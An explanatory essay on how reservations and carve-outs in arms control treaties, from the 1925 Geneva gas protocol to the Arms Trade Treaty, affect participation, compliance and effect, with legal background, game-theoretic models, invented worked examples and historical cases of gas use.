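# Reservations and carve-outs in arms control and their effect on compliance

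## What are reservations and carve-outs, and what does treaty law allow?

Arms control treaties limit or ban weapons, and most of them contain exceptions. An exception here means anything that frees a state from part of a treaty's rules, whatever its legal form. Some governments will not join a treaty without one, but critics argue that exceptions often permit the conduct the treaty was meant to stop.

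Arms control treaties differ on whether states can join with reservations. France became a full party to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of poison gas in war, but reserved the right to stop observing the ban against any enemy whose forces or allies broke it first. The 1997 landmine convention allows no such exception. Its parties undertake "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, and Article 19 prohibits reservations to any article (UN Mine Action Service, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*).

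A treaty that bans reservations can still contain exceptions. Article 3 of the same convention lets parties keep some mines for training people to find and clear them.

### The forms an exception can take

A state can create an exception alone by making a statement when it signs or joins a treaty. The statement is a reservation if it excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state, as the French statement on gas does. If the state only explains how it reads a provision, the statement is an interpretive declaration. Kazakhstan made one when it joined the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates international transfers of conventional weapons. According to the United Nations' official record of parties and statements, *Arms Trade Treaty*, Kazakhstan reads the Russian word for "diversion" in one paragraph as "illegal diversion". Declarations can also tighten a rule. The treaty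 requires a state to refuse an export that carries an "overriding risk" of certain harms, and New Zealand declared that it takes this to mean a "substantial risk", which requires refusal at a lower level of risk.

A statement can be a reservation even if the government that made it calls it something else. Edwards (1989), in *Reservations to Treaties*, describes two cases in which international tribunals reached this conclusion. One was a 1977 arbitration between Britain and France over the continental shelf. In the other, *Belilos*, the European Court of Human Rights found that a Swiss "interpretative declaration" worked as a reservation, and then held it invalid. Edwards thinks both results are sensible but notes the drawback that other governments have to work out for themselves what a statement does.

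The remaining forms are carve-outs, which negotiators write into the agreed text and which every party may use.

- A theatre exception covers one place. The United States asked for one in the landmine talks, for the Korean Peninsula, and did not get it.
- A permitted purpose is an allowed use of something the treaty otherwise bans. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention police may use tear gas, while soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.
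- A definitional exclusion puts some weapons outside the ban from the start. A mine designed to explode under a vehicle does not become an anti-personnel mine because it also carries a device that sets it off when someone tampers with it.
- An interoperability clause lets parties fight alongside allies who have not joined. Article 21 of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is the standard example.
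- A national security exemption removes military or security matters from a rule or from inspection. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty may leave national security information out of their annual reports, under Article 13 of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Arms Trade Treaty* (2015), the British government's print of the text.
- A transition period delays a duty. Parties to the landmine convention have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear their minefields, and they can ask for more time to clear.

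Carve-outs also differ in who decides whether they apply and whether other parties can see how they are used. The training exception for landmines is fairly strict on both points. A party may keep only the minimum number "absolutely necessary", and it must report the types and quantities every year. Under the text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), by contrast, the duties to declare and destroy chemical weapons do not apply, "at the discretion of a State Party", to weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1977 and that remain buried, or that were dumped at sea before 1985. This clause is self-judging, meaning that the state that benefits decides whether to use it. Because that state does not have to declare the weapons, other parties may never learn how much the clause covers.

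### When a state may make a reservation

For most of the nineteenth century, a state either accepted a multilateral treaty in full or stayed out. Parisi and Ševčenko trace in *Treaty Reservations and the Economics of Article 21 (1)* how this softened into a unanimity rule, under which a reservation was valid only if every other party accepted it, at least by silence. In 1928, Latin American states adopted a looser rule. A reserving state could have treaty relations only with the states that accepted its reservation, so one treaty became a set of slightly different bilateral agreements.

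The two approaches came into conflict over the Genocide Convention of 1948. Several states attached reservations, others objected, and the UN Secretary-General had to know whether to count the reserving states as parties. The General Assembly put the question to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. The court answered by seven votes to five in *Reservations to the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1951), which is the origin of the modern test. Under that test, a reserving state can be a party despite objections, but only if its reservation is compatible with the "object and purpose" of the convention.

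The majority was weighing participation against integrity, meaning keeping the agreed text whole. The drafters had wanted as many states as possible to join, and excluding a state over a minor reservation would reduce the convention's reach and moral authority. But they could not have meant to sacrifice the convention's purpose for "a vain desire to secure as many participants as possible". The majority therefore based its test on how seriously a reservation undermines that purpose.

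The Court confined its answer to the Genocide Convention, and part of its reasoning applies poorly to arms control. It argued that parties to such a convention have only a common interest at stake, not individual ones, so their rights and duties need not be balanced against each other. But in arms control, a government often gives up a weapon largely because its rivals do, so an exception for one rival changes the bargain for everyone else.

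States nevertheless generalised the test when they wrote the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1969. Under Article 19 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 1980), a state may make a reservation when it signs or joins a treaty unless the treaty prohibits that reservation, the treaty allows only specified reservations that do not include it, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Article 20 keeps the old unanimity rule, which requires every party to accept a reservation, where the small number of negotiating states and the treaty's purpose show that each consented only on condition that all would apply the whole text. An arms agreement among a few rival powers could well meet that description.

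The United States has signed the Vienna Convention but not ratified it. Edwards reports that the United States still adjusted its practice to fit the Convention's articles on reservations, and that tribunals have applied those articles to states that were not parties.

The test's weakness is that no particular body applies it. The 1951 opinion left each state to judge compatibility "individually and from its own standpoint", and the Vienna Convention does not designate anyone to decide either. The effect of a reservation that fails the test is also contested. *Article 21. Legal effects of reservations and of objections to reservations*, a legal commentary on the Vienna Convention, calls this the most difficult issue in the field and concludes that an impermissible reservation is void. It is still unsettled whether the state then stays bound without its reservation, as Switzerland did after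 *Belilos*, or was never properly a party.

The test is also less demanding than it sounds. Many states joined the Genocide Convention while reserving against Article IX, the clause that lets one party take another to the International Court of Justice. In 2006 the Court upheld Rwanda's reservation to that article, reasoning that it affected the Court's jurisdiction but not the substantive duties. Scholars still dispute the point, as the University of Birmingham's *From Rwanda to Sudan* shows. The ruling is worrying for weapons treaties because, by the same logic, a state could accept a ban in full but reserve against the means of enforcing it.

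### Objections, and why a reservation cuts both ways

Once a state has made a permissible reservation, the other states can accept it, object to it, or do nothing. Doing nothing counts as acceptance after twelve months. Ordinarily, a single acceptance is enough to make the reserving state a party to the treaty.

Under Article 21, a reservation changes the obligations of both the state that made it and the state that accepted it, to the same extent. Suppose state A joins a ban on gas but reserves the right to retaliate in kind, and state B accepts the reservation. A may then retaliate with gas against B, and B may do the same against A. The ban still applies as written between B and a third party C, neither of which made a reservation.

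An objection to a reservation does not stop the treaty from operating between the two states unless the objecting state definitely says that it should. Otherwise, the provision in question does not apply between them "to the extent of the reservation". Where a reservation simply removes a duty, this leaves the objecting state about where acceptance would have left it. The objection puts a protest on record and may embarrass the reserving government, but the exception survives. A state that wants more has to refuse treaty relations with the reserving state altogether, which in arms control means releasing that state from all its obligations to the objector under the treaty, including those not in dispute.

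Parisi and Ševčenko argue that reciprocity limits reservations more than objections do. They start from a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Each state would like to exempt itself while its partners stay bound, but if all of them do so, the fragmented treaty that results serves them worse than the text without reservations. Article 21 prevents one-sided exemptions by giving a reserving state's partners the same exemption. Both sides are then either bound or free, so if both prefer to be bound, neither makes a reservation.

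Parisi and Ševčenko make clear that the argument depends on the states being in similar positions. It suits an extradition treaty, where no government knows whether it will be requesting a fugitive or handing one over. It fails when the parties know in advance who gains from the exception, as they often do in weapons treaties. A reciprocal right to lay mines along a particular border is valuable to the army stationed there but worthless to a country on another continent, and a reciprocal right to keep a chemical arsenal is of little use to a state that has none. They conclude that only an express ban on reservations will keep a treaty intact when positions are that unequal.

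### What four weapons treaties allow

The negotiators of three major weapons treaties banned reservations. The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban is slightly less strict. According to *Article XXII Reservations* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, states may not make reservations to the articles, but they may make them to the annexes, which hold the lists of chemicals and the inspection procedures, if these are compatible with the convention's object and purpose. The Arms Trade Treaty has no such ban. Its reservations clause, reprinted in the Cambridge University Press commentary *Article 25* (2021), does little more than repeat the Vienna test.

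| Treaty | Reservations | When withdrawal takes effect | Reasons the state must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine convention (1997) | None (Art. 19) | After six months; if the state is then in an armed conflict, not before the conflict ends (Art. 20) | Full explanation |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | None (Art. 19) | Same as the landmine convention (Art. 20) | Full explanation |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | None to the articles; to the annexes only if compatible with object and purpose (Art. XXII) | After 90 days' notice (Art. XVI) | The "extraordinary events" that have jeopardised its supreme interests |
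| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | Any that are compatible with object and purpose (Art. 25) | After 90 days, or later if the state so chooses (Art. 24) | None |

The table includes withdrawal because it is the option left to a state that cannot get an exception. The landmine and cluster munition conventions are the strictest on reservations and also take the longest to leave, especially for a state at war. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state judges for itself whether it has met the condition for leaving. It may withdraw if "it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, according to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Suspension is separate from withdrawal, and Article 57 of the Vienna Convention allows it where the treaty provides for it or every party consents.

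The Arms Trade Treaty allows reservations, but the UN record labels none of the statements by its 118 parties as one, although Denmark excluded Greenland and the Faroe Islands by a separate notice. One likely reason is that the text is already loose, so governments have little to reserve against. They may decide for themselves whether a risk is "overriding" and may keep security information out of their reports. The treaty also does not apply when a state moves its own weapons abroad for its own use and keeps ownership of them.

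### Participation, compliance and effect

Arguments about exceptions tend to run together three things that can move in different directions.

Participation is how many states join and how much of the weapon or activity they account for. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans nearly all reservations and has 193 parties, according to the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons*, far more than the permissive Arms Trade Treaty. The comparison shows that a right to make reservations is neither necessary nor sufficient for wide membership, though two treaties on different subjects are weak evidence about cause. Counting parties can also mislead because it ignores their share of the activity. The United States, the world's largest arms exporter, signed the Arms Trade Treaty but never ratified it, and Russia never signed.

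A state complies with a treaty when its conduct matches its obligations, and the treaty has an effect when it changes that conduct. A state that never owned a landmine complies with the landmine convention from its first day, though the convention has not altered its arsenal. A treaty can also have an effect on a state that violates it. Albania acknowledged having sixteen tons of chemical weapons in 2003, broke the Chemical Weapons Convention by missing its destruction deadline in April 2007, and finished destroying the stock that July.

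Exceptions drive compliance and effect apart, and some simple arithmetic shows how. Take everything a party would have done without the treaty, *A*. Once it joins, that activity divides into the part it stops (*S*), the part it continues under an exception (*E*) and the part it continues in violation (*V*):

*A* = *S* + *E* + *V*

Compliance depends on *V*. Effect depends on *S*. Leakage, the share of the activity that continues under an exception, is *E*/*A*.

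A hypothetical state would ship 100 consignments of a weapon a year if no treaty applied. Under a ban with no exceptions, it stops 70 and ships 30 illegally. If the treaty instead exempts shipments the state considers necessary for its security, and 25 of the 30 qualify, violations fall from 30 to 5 and the share of its activity consistent with the treaty rises from 70 to 95 per cent, even though it still ships 30 consignments. The state may then use the exemption to resume 20 shipments it had stopped. It would then ship 50 consignments, 45 of them exempt, and still commit only 5 violations.

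| Hypothetical case | Stopped (*S*) | Under exception (*E*) | Violations (*V*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Exception, conduct unchanged | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| Exception, 20 shipments resumed | 50 | 45 | 5 |

The buried chemical shells are a real example of this. A government that leaves them in the ground under the exception does not violate the treaty, even though the shells still exist.

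The broad exception may still be the right choice. If the state would have refused to join the strict ban and shipped all 100 consignments, a treaty that stops 50 is a large improvement. Judging the exception therefore requires knowing what the state would have done without it, which a compliance record doesn't show. Often the record doesn't show *E* either. Parties to the landmine convention must report how many mines they keep for training, but a party to the Arms Trade Treaty can leave a sensitive shipment out of its annual report and still comply fully.

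## Why might an exception widen a treaty, and why might it weaken one?

An exception can bring more states into a treaty while reducing what each gives up. Whether it helps overall depends on which effect is larger. Political scientists have worked out fairly precisely what drives each effect, but mostly for trade agreements, and parts of their reasoning don't apply well to arms control.

### Why governments join when there is a way out

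A government may be willing to accept every provision of a treaty except one that would stop it from defending a border or fighting beside an ally. If it has to accept that provision to join, it may stay out, and then none of the treaty binds it. An exception for that provision can allow the government to join and be bound by the rest.

Other governments could accept the whole text today but worry about what they will need in ten years. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) models this problem for trade agreements with an escape clause, which lets a country temporarily suspend its concessions without violating or abandoning the agreement. In the model, two countries first bargain over the terms, including a penalty for using the escape clause, and then set their trade barriers in repeated rounds. In each round a shock, such as an unexpected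 fall in prices, changes how hard each country's firms press for protection. Each government knows its own current situation, but neither can foresee later shocks.

Without an escape clause in a trade agreement, a government under severe pressure raises its trade barriers, its partner retaliates, and the agreement may collapse. An escape clause lets the government raise its barriers, accept the penalty and go back to cooperating in the next round. The partner tolerates this because it may want to use the clause itself one day. The agreement therefore survives shocks that would otherwise have ended it, and governments are more willing to sign.

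The effect of an escape clause depends on the penalty for using it. A government in trouble will abandon the agreement if the penalty is too high, but if it is too low, governments will use the clause so often that the agreement achieves little. In the postwar trade system, the penalties varied. A country that invoked the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or face retaliation. A complaint that foreign firms were "dumping" goods at unfairly low prices carried neither penalty, which is why some economists call antidumping law a poor man's escape clause. Rosendorff and Milner point out that governments will use the options with lower penalties more often.

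Escape clauses may also shorten negotiations. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, observes that states must agree on terms before they can enforce them, and that a long-lasting agreement is easier to enforce but harder to negotiate. It is easier to enforce because a cheat has more future cooperation to lose. But a state that expects to live with the terms for decades has more reason to hold out for better ones. Fearon thinks this may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than theories that consider only cheating. An escape clause gives states less reason to hold out, since a state that gets a poor deal can deviate later and accept a penalty. Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal, who edited the research project that included Rosendorff and Milner's work, conjecture that agreements will be more flexible where the future is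 uncertain and where states disagree over how to share the gains.

This model may apply only partly to weapons. Rosendorff and Milner note that the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced the American and Soviet nuclear agreements of the 1970s, included no such clause. The exceptions that weapons treaties do contain mostly lack the two features the model relies on, a time limit and a burden on the state that uses them. A state that leaves old chemical shells in the ground takes on no burden by doing so, and its permission never expires. If the model is right, states will overuse an exception like that. The closest equivalent in arms control is probably the extra time a party to the landmine convention can request to clear its minefields, because it has to ask the other parties and justify the request.

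The partner's tolerance is also harder to get. *Why States Follow the Rules* (Kreps and Arend, 2006) describes a school of thought that holds that states adhere less to security agreements because a defection can do immediate and grave harm. A government can put up with a year of steel tariffs, but it is unlikely to accept a year of gas attacks on the understanding that its neighbour will then resume compliance. A right to withdraw reassures a hesitant government that it can get out, but it is a cruder substitute because using it ends every obligation, including those that were causing no trouble.

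### Reciprocity, and what happens when it fails

No clause penalizes a state for making a reservation, but reciprocity can still put that state at a disadvantage, because it frees the other side from the same obligation. Parisi and Ševčenko rely on this logic, which some invented numbers can illustrate.

In a simple model, two states each score 3 if both give up a weapon and 1 if both keep it. If only one keeps it, that state scores 4 and the other scores 0. Without reciprocity, each state does better by reserving the right to keep the weapon, whatever the other does (4 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so both reserve and each scores 1. With reciprocity, one state's reservation also frees the other to keep the weapon, which rules out the outcomes where only one state is armed. A reservation would then lower each state's score from 3 to 1, so neither makes one.

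Suppose instead that one state believes it can defend its long border only with the weapon. It scores 3 if both sides keep the weapon and 2 if both give it up. This state will enter a reservation, and reciprocity won't deter it, because it would rather both sides keep the weapon than both give it up.

A state that protects itself with a self-judging exception, whose scope it decides for itself, may find an opponent using that exception against it. France had accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice except over matters that France itself regarded as domestic. When France sued Norway over the repayment of loans, Norway, which had made no such exception, relied on the French one. In 1957 the Court agreed and declined to hear the case.

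Reservations are fairly rare. In 1980, the legal scholar John King Gamble found that 85 per cent of multilateral treaties had none and only 61 treaties had more than three. Parisi and Ševčenko, who cite his count, attribute much of this rarity to reciprocity. The count cannot confirm their explanation, because a treaty may also have no reservations if it bans them or contains little that states object to.

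When states know in advance that their interests are unequal, negotiators often use a package deal, in which every state accepts the whole text. The best-known example is the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea. Its drafters banned reservations because coastal states, shipping states and others had traded concessions across many subjects. The American delegation reported that a reservation would let one state take back a concession for which another had given something in return.

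Most states signed the convention despite its ban on reservations, with 157 signatories in all. The United States stayed out over the rules on deep seabed mining, and Parisi and Ševčenko think that more flexibility might have changed the Reagan administration's mind. Kreps and Arend recount that President Reagan nevertheless announced in 1983 that the United States would follow the provisions on navigation and overflight towards any state that did the same. Refusing the exception therefore lost the convention a member, but the United States still undertook to follow some of its rules, in effect writing its own reservation from outside. Some parties may have done something similar from inside, since an early analysis of the 146 declarations that states attached to the convention found about a dozen that might really be reservations.

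### How an exception can leave a treaty shallow

In the early 1990s, a group of scholars found that states generally comply with their treaties even with little enforcement. The scholars concluded that enforcement matters little and that most violations should be remedied through help and discussion. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept the finding but reject the conclusion. They compare treaties to school orchestras, which may rehearse less without making more mistakes if they switch to easier music. States likewise choose what they sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break.

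The compliance record leaves out a treaty's depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their model explains why deep treaties are scarce. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each can gain by cheating on an agreement to cut them. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so a deeper agreement needs a heavier punishment to deter cheating. Two rounds of retaliation are enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, while permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of up to about 37 per cent. States that are unwilling to punish each other have to accept a shallower agreement.

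The history of arms control partly fits this. SALT II, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1979, required cuts in launchers and bombers. But it let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40 per cent, and Downs and colleagues estimated that it allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The two governments could therefore comply while carrying out most of their existing plans. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and states cheated on it. The Japanese cruiser *Atago*, for example, exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, as did an Italian cruiser.

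The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) is harder to classify. It cut the nuclear delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 per cent and warheads by about 40 per cent, without strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that, on a simple reading, such agreements count against their argument. They reply that the cuts came as the Soviet Union was falling apart, so the earlier rate of arms production is a poor guide to what would have happened without a treaty.

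Like a modest limit, an exception can make a treaty shallow, but the effect is less obvious because the ban still sounds complete and the compliance record may even improve, as in the example of the hypothetical arms shipments.

This is a reason to distrust compliance figures, but not necessarily a reason for negotiators to refuse exceptions. Downs and colleagues favour stronger enforcement, but arms control has little enforcement available, especially against a major power. If states will not support heavy enforcement, a demanding ban may collapse, and an exception for the case where they are most tempted to cheat could keep the remaining rules intact.

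### The argument for an absolute rule

Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions also object to exceptions because of their effect on states that never join. They want to make these weapons so disreputable that even those states hesitate to use them. An absolute ban helps because it makes any use wrong, so people can condemn it without first establishing where the weapon was used, against whom or under what necessity. Governments, manufacturers and investors then have reason to avoid association with the weapons, which makes them harder for outsiders to buy and use.

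An exception for military need weakens a treaty from the start, because the parties concede that the weapon is acceptable when the need is great enough, and almost any army can describe its own need that way. The exception also keeps production and training going, so the weapon is available when the next war begins.

The argument is weakest in assuming that shame influences states that have already refused to join. Structural realists, who hold that states care above all about security because no higher authority protects them, would expect shame to have little effect. In Kreps and Arend's account of this view, states will adhere least to regimes that limit their means of defence, including bans on weapons that others think inhumane, and some will sign only for appearances. Kreps and Arend themselves do not go that far, and they list a regime's "normativity" among the factors that shape adherence,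 along with the state's position in the international system, the loss of sovereignty and the arrangements for verification.

The campaigners' argument also applies much more to exceptions that permit use in war, because those are the ones that threaten a weapon's stigma. No government could use the landmine convention's training exception to justify laying a minefield.

### A worked example

An invented example combines all of these effects. A strict ban on some weapon would attract states that hold 30 per cent of the world's stock. A ban with an exception would attract those states and others, which together hold 80 per cent. If every party complied, parties to the strict ban would keep none of these weapons, and parties to the other would keep only those the exception permits.

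The strict ban removes 30 per cent of the world's stock. If leakage under the looser treaty is a fifth, its members keep 16 of their 80 percentage points and scrap the other 64, more than twice as much. In general, where *P* is the share of the stock that each treaty covers and *L* is leakage, the looser treaty removes more as long as:

*P*(loose) × (1 − *L*) > *P*(strict)

Here the two treaties break even when leakage reaches 1 − 30/80, or 62.5 per cent.

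It matters which members account for the leakage. The states that join only because of the exception hold 50 of the 80 points. If they kept all their weapons and the other members kept none, leakage would be 50/80, or 62.5 per cent, and the treaty would remove the same 30 points as the strict ban. Leaving aside departures and effects on outsiders, the looser treaty can do worse than the ban only if states that would have given the weapon up anyway use the exception to keep some of it. That is a good reason to limit an exception to the state or place that needs it. A theatre exception can do this, whereas a broad carve-out for "national security" lets every member keep some weapons.

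Exceptions can also spread. A government allowed to keep the weapon for one border may decide that a second border is similar enough to qualify, and other governments may adopt the same reading. If leakage starts at 20 per cent and rises by five points a year, the looser treaty falls behind the strict one only in the ninth year, so anyone who judged it after three or four years would have called it a success.

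But weapons outside a treaty can put pressure on its members to leave. The strict ban leaves 70 per cent of the stock with non-members, some of them next door to members. If threatened members leave and take a third of the ban's coverage with them, it removes only 20 per cent of the stock. The looser treaty would do as badly only if leakage reached 75 per cent. Members can also leave the looser treaty, for instance because they object to a rival lawfully keeping its weapons. If departures cut its coverage from 80 to 55 per cent of the stock and leakage among the remaining members stays at a fifth, it removes 44 per cent.

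To match the looser treaty's 64 per cent, the strict ban would have to shame outsiders, as campaigners argue it can, into scrapping 34 of their 70 points, or nearly half of what they own. This assumes that the looser treaty has no such influence on outsiders.

| Hypothetical case | Strict ban removes | Ban with exception removes | Break-even leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case, leakage of 20% | 30% | 64% | 62.5% |
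| Exception spreads until leakage is 70% | 30% | 24% | 62.5% |
| Members holding 10 points leave the strict ban | 20% | 64% | 75% |
| Members holding 25 points leave the looser treaty | 30% | 44% | about 45% |
| Stigma leads outsiders to scrap half their stock under the strict ban | 65% | 64% | about 19% |

The example treats all weapons as equal, so it overstates the benefit of the looser treaty. States ask for exceptions to cover the weapons they most expect to need, so the fifth they keep may do much more than a fifth of the harm.

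### What the statistical studies measure

To apply this arithmetic to a real treaty, we would need to know which states would have joined under different terms and how they would then have behaved. The best statistical work on anything similar concerns the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which every member except five recognised nuclear powers forgoes nuclear weapons. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, summarises 13 quantitative studies. Six found less proliferation among members, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

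Selection makes the treaty's effect hard to measure. Some governments joined because they never wanted nuclear weapons, so the treaty changed nothing for them. Others wanted the weapons but joined under pressure from allies or for access to civilian technology, and were then constrained by inspections and the threat of sanctions. Still others joined under leaders who had no nuclear ambitions, and later leaders regretted it. All three groups look the same in the data, and a government that wants nuclear weapons has strong reason to hide it.

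Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They paired "country-years" (one country in one year) that were similar on a range of characteristics, including the estimated likelihood of ratifying the treaty, with one member and one non-member in each pair. They estimated the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members, nearly a sixfold difference. Matching only accounts for characteristics that researchers can measure, so hidden intentions may still explain some of the gap. According to CSIS, Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks suggest that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

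If the study's estimate is even roughly right, membership of an arms control treaty can change a state's conduct, so wide participation has some value. The study can't be used to judge whether exceptions are a good way to widen participation, because it compares members with non-members, and all the members whose restraint it measures are bound by the same ban.

Researchers studying reservations have mostly counted them. Buys (2016), in *Conditions in U.S. Treaty Practice*, assembled 380 multilateral treaties that the United States joined between 1960 and 2009 and recorded the conditions the Senate attached. These include reservations, statements of interpretation and declarations about domestic law, so not all are exceptions. The share of treaties with a condition rose from about 11 per cent in the 1970s to 34 per cent in the 2000s. Buys puts the overall rate at 29 per cent, but that figure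 seems to include some treaties more than once, because the numbers for each decade add up to 79 treaties with conditions, or about 21 per cent.

The Senate attached conditions to five of eight treaties on non-nuclear weapons and ten of 19 on human rights, but to only 14 per cent of trade treaties. Buys suggests that trade treaties attract few conditions because a condition would upset a reciprocal bargain. But weapons treaties are often reciprocal bargains too, and they are among the most likely to carry conditions. A better explanation would be that a power with forces around the world has needs that most of its treaty partners don't share. Eight treaties are too few to settle the matter, though. The sample also leaves out every treaty that the United States refused to join, which is where the effect of denying an exception would appear.

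Two examples in Buys's article count against the usual suspicion of countries that make reservations, though Buys does not measure how the United States behaved after joining the treaties. When the United States joined the main treaty on civil and political rights, it reserved the right to execute people for crimes they committed as minors. The Supreme Court ruled such executions unconstitutional in 2005, and the reservation has had no practical effect since. Another convention requires police to tell arrested foreigners that they may contact their consulate. The Senate approved it without a federalism condition, which would have left part of the implementation to the US states. Many state and local police forces ignored the duty, which led to hundreds of lawsuits and three cases against the United States at the International Court of Justice.

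The wording of an exception may affect how many states use it. The legal scholar Jean Galbraith, cited by Buys, studied clauses that send disputes to the International Court of Justice and found that states' acceptance of the Court depends more on whether the clause asks them to opt in or opt out than on how they calculate their interests. If the same is true of weapons treaties, negotiators could limit how many states use an exception by requiring each state to claim it, instead of granting it to all of them in the text.

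Kreps and Arend come closest to asking which states support arms control. They examine how nineteen global and regional powers dealt with four agreements: the landmine convention, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the agreement that created the World Trade Organization. They conclude that a state's position in the international system is among the strongest influences on how far it adheres. They built their theory from these cases, so the cases can't also test it.

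None of these studies compares the later conduct of states that made reservations to a weapons treaty with that of states that did not. One reason is that the main modern weapons treaties either ban reservations or have attracted hardly any, so there are few cases to compare.

Even with more cases, a simple comparison of states with and without exceptions would mislead. States that ask for an exception usually own the weapon, expect to fight, or depend on an ally that has it. They would probably use the weapon more than other states with or without the exception, so the exception would look more harmful than it is. The comparison could instead make reservations look harmless or even beneficial, because a government that means to obey a treaty has a reason to reserve against the parts it cannot carry out, while one that joins for show can accept everything. A better test would follow the same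 state before and after it gave up a reservation and check whether its arsenal or military plans changed.

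## What did the reservations to the 1925 gas protocol do?

The Geneva Protocol is a good case for studying what reservations do, because dozens of states attached them and several later wars tested the ban. The protocol prohibits the use in war of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare", but it does not prohibit making or storing either kind of weapon, and it provides for no inspections. It had 146 parties in April 2025, and Honduras and Andorra have joined since.

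Zanders (2025) recounts in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the treaty began as a United States proposal, made at a conference on the arms trade, to restrict exports of poison gas. States without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them helpless against neighbours who could make their own. The Italian delegate, General de Marinis, argued that a trade ban mattered far less than a promise by all states not to use gas. Delegates also worried that Soviet Russia, which was absent, might stay outside any agreement. They settled on a ban on use that any state could join, and left disarmament to a later conference.

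### How the ban became a promise not to strike first

France ratified first, in 1926, with two conditions that many other states copied. The protocol would bind France only towards other parties, and not towards any enemy that broke the ban or whose allies did. The first condition left a government free to use gas against a non-party at any time. The second let it retaliate with gas, so among the parties the protocol was only a promise not to use gas first.

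Zanders argues that the protocol's own text had much the same effect as the reservations. The parties "agree to be bound as between themselves", which makes the protocol a contract. It therefore doesn't protect non-parties, colonies or insurgents, and one side's breach frees the other to retaliate. Germany's conduct supports this reading. It had joined without a reservation, but when war broke out in 1939 it promised to observe the protocol only as long as its enemies did.

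The reservations widened the right to retaliate. Suppose state A is at war with B, and B's ally C uses gas. B has complied with the protocol, but if A has the standard reservation, it may use gas against B as well as C. Some states went further, according to the depositary's notices in the United Nations' *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous* (1971). Mongolia's reservation also covers attacks on Mongolia's allies. Israel's applies if "groups or individuals" operating from an enemy state's territory use gas, even if that state's army has not.

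Parisi and Ševčenko's argument that reciprocity discourages reservations does not hold for the 1925 protocol. A state loses nothing by giving its enemies the same right to retaliate unless it means to use gas first. The threat of retaliation even gave the treaty some of the enforcement it otherwise lacked, though only for states that had gas to retaliate with.

France, as depositary, keeps the official record of who has joined and on what terms, but published lists of the reservations don't fully agree. ProCon's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous* (1925) reproduces a US list from about 1991 that marks 38 of roughly 130 parties as having reservations. Of these, 31 had both standard reservations and three had only the retaliation reservation. Another three, the Netherlands, Suriname and the United States, reserved the right to retaliate with chemical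 weapons but not biological ones. Syria's only condition was that joining did not mean recognising Israel.

At least seven of the 38, including Botswana and Singapore, had inherited Britain's reservations at independence. The list omits Israel and Vietnam, which also had reservations, and does not mark Ireland, which had already withdrawn its own. Including states named in other records, about 50 have held a reservation at some time.

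### Who used gas, and on what grounds

Italy ratified the protocol in 1928 without a reservation. From December 1935 its aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous* dates Ethiopia's membership to 7 October 1935, four days after the Italian invasion began, while the US list gives 18 September. On either date, both countries were parties when the gas attacks started. Italy at first denied the attacks and later defended them as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. The standard reservation would not have helped Italy, because Ethiopia had not used gas. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, imposed limited sanctions over the invasion and lifted them in 1936, after Italy had won.

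Germany, Italy, Britain, France and the Soviet Union were all parties to the protocol during the Second World War. Britain, France and the Soviet Union had both standard reservations. All five countries had gas but hardly used it on European battlefields. Exceptions included German attacks with toxic smoke on Soviet troops sheltering underground in Crimea. Away from the battlefield, Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its extermination camps.

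Fear of retaliation is the most common explanation for this restraint. In May 1942 Churchill publicly warned that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use it against Germany. Hitler's advisers also told him, wrongly, that the Allies probably had nerve agents like Germany's. Japan's conduct fits the same explanation. Japan used gas repeatedly in China, which could not retaliate with gas, but avoided large-scale use against the United States. Japan had signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1970.

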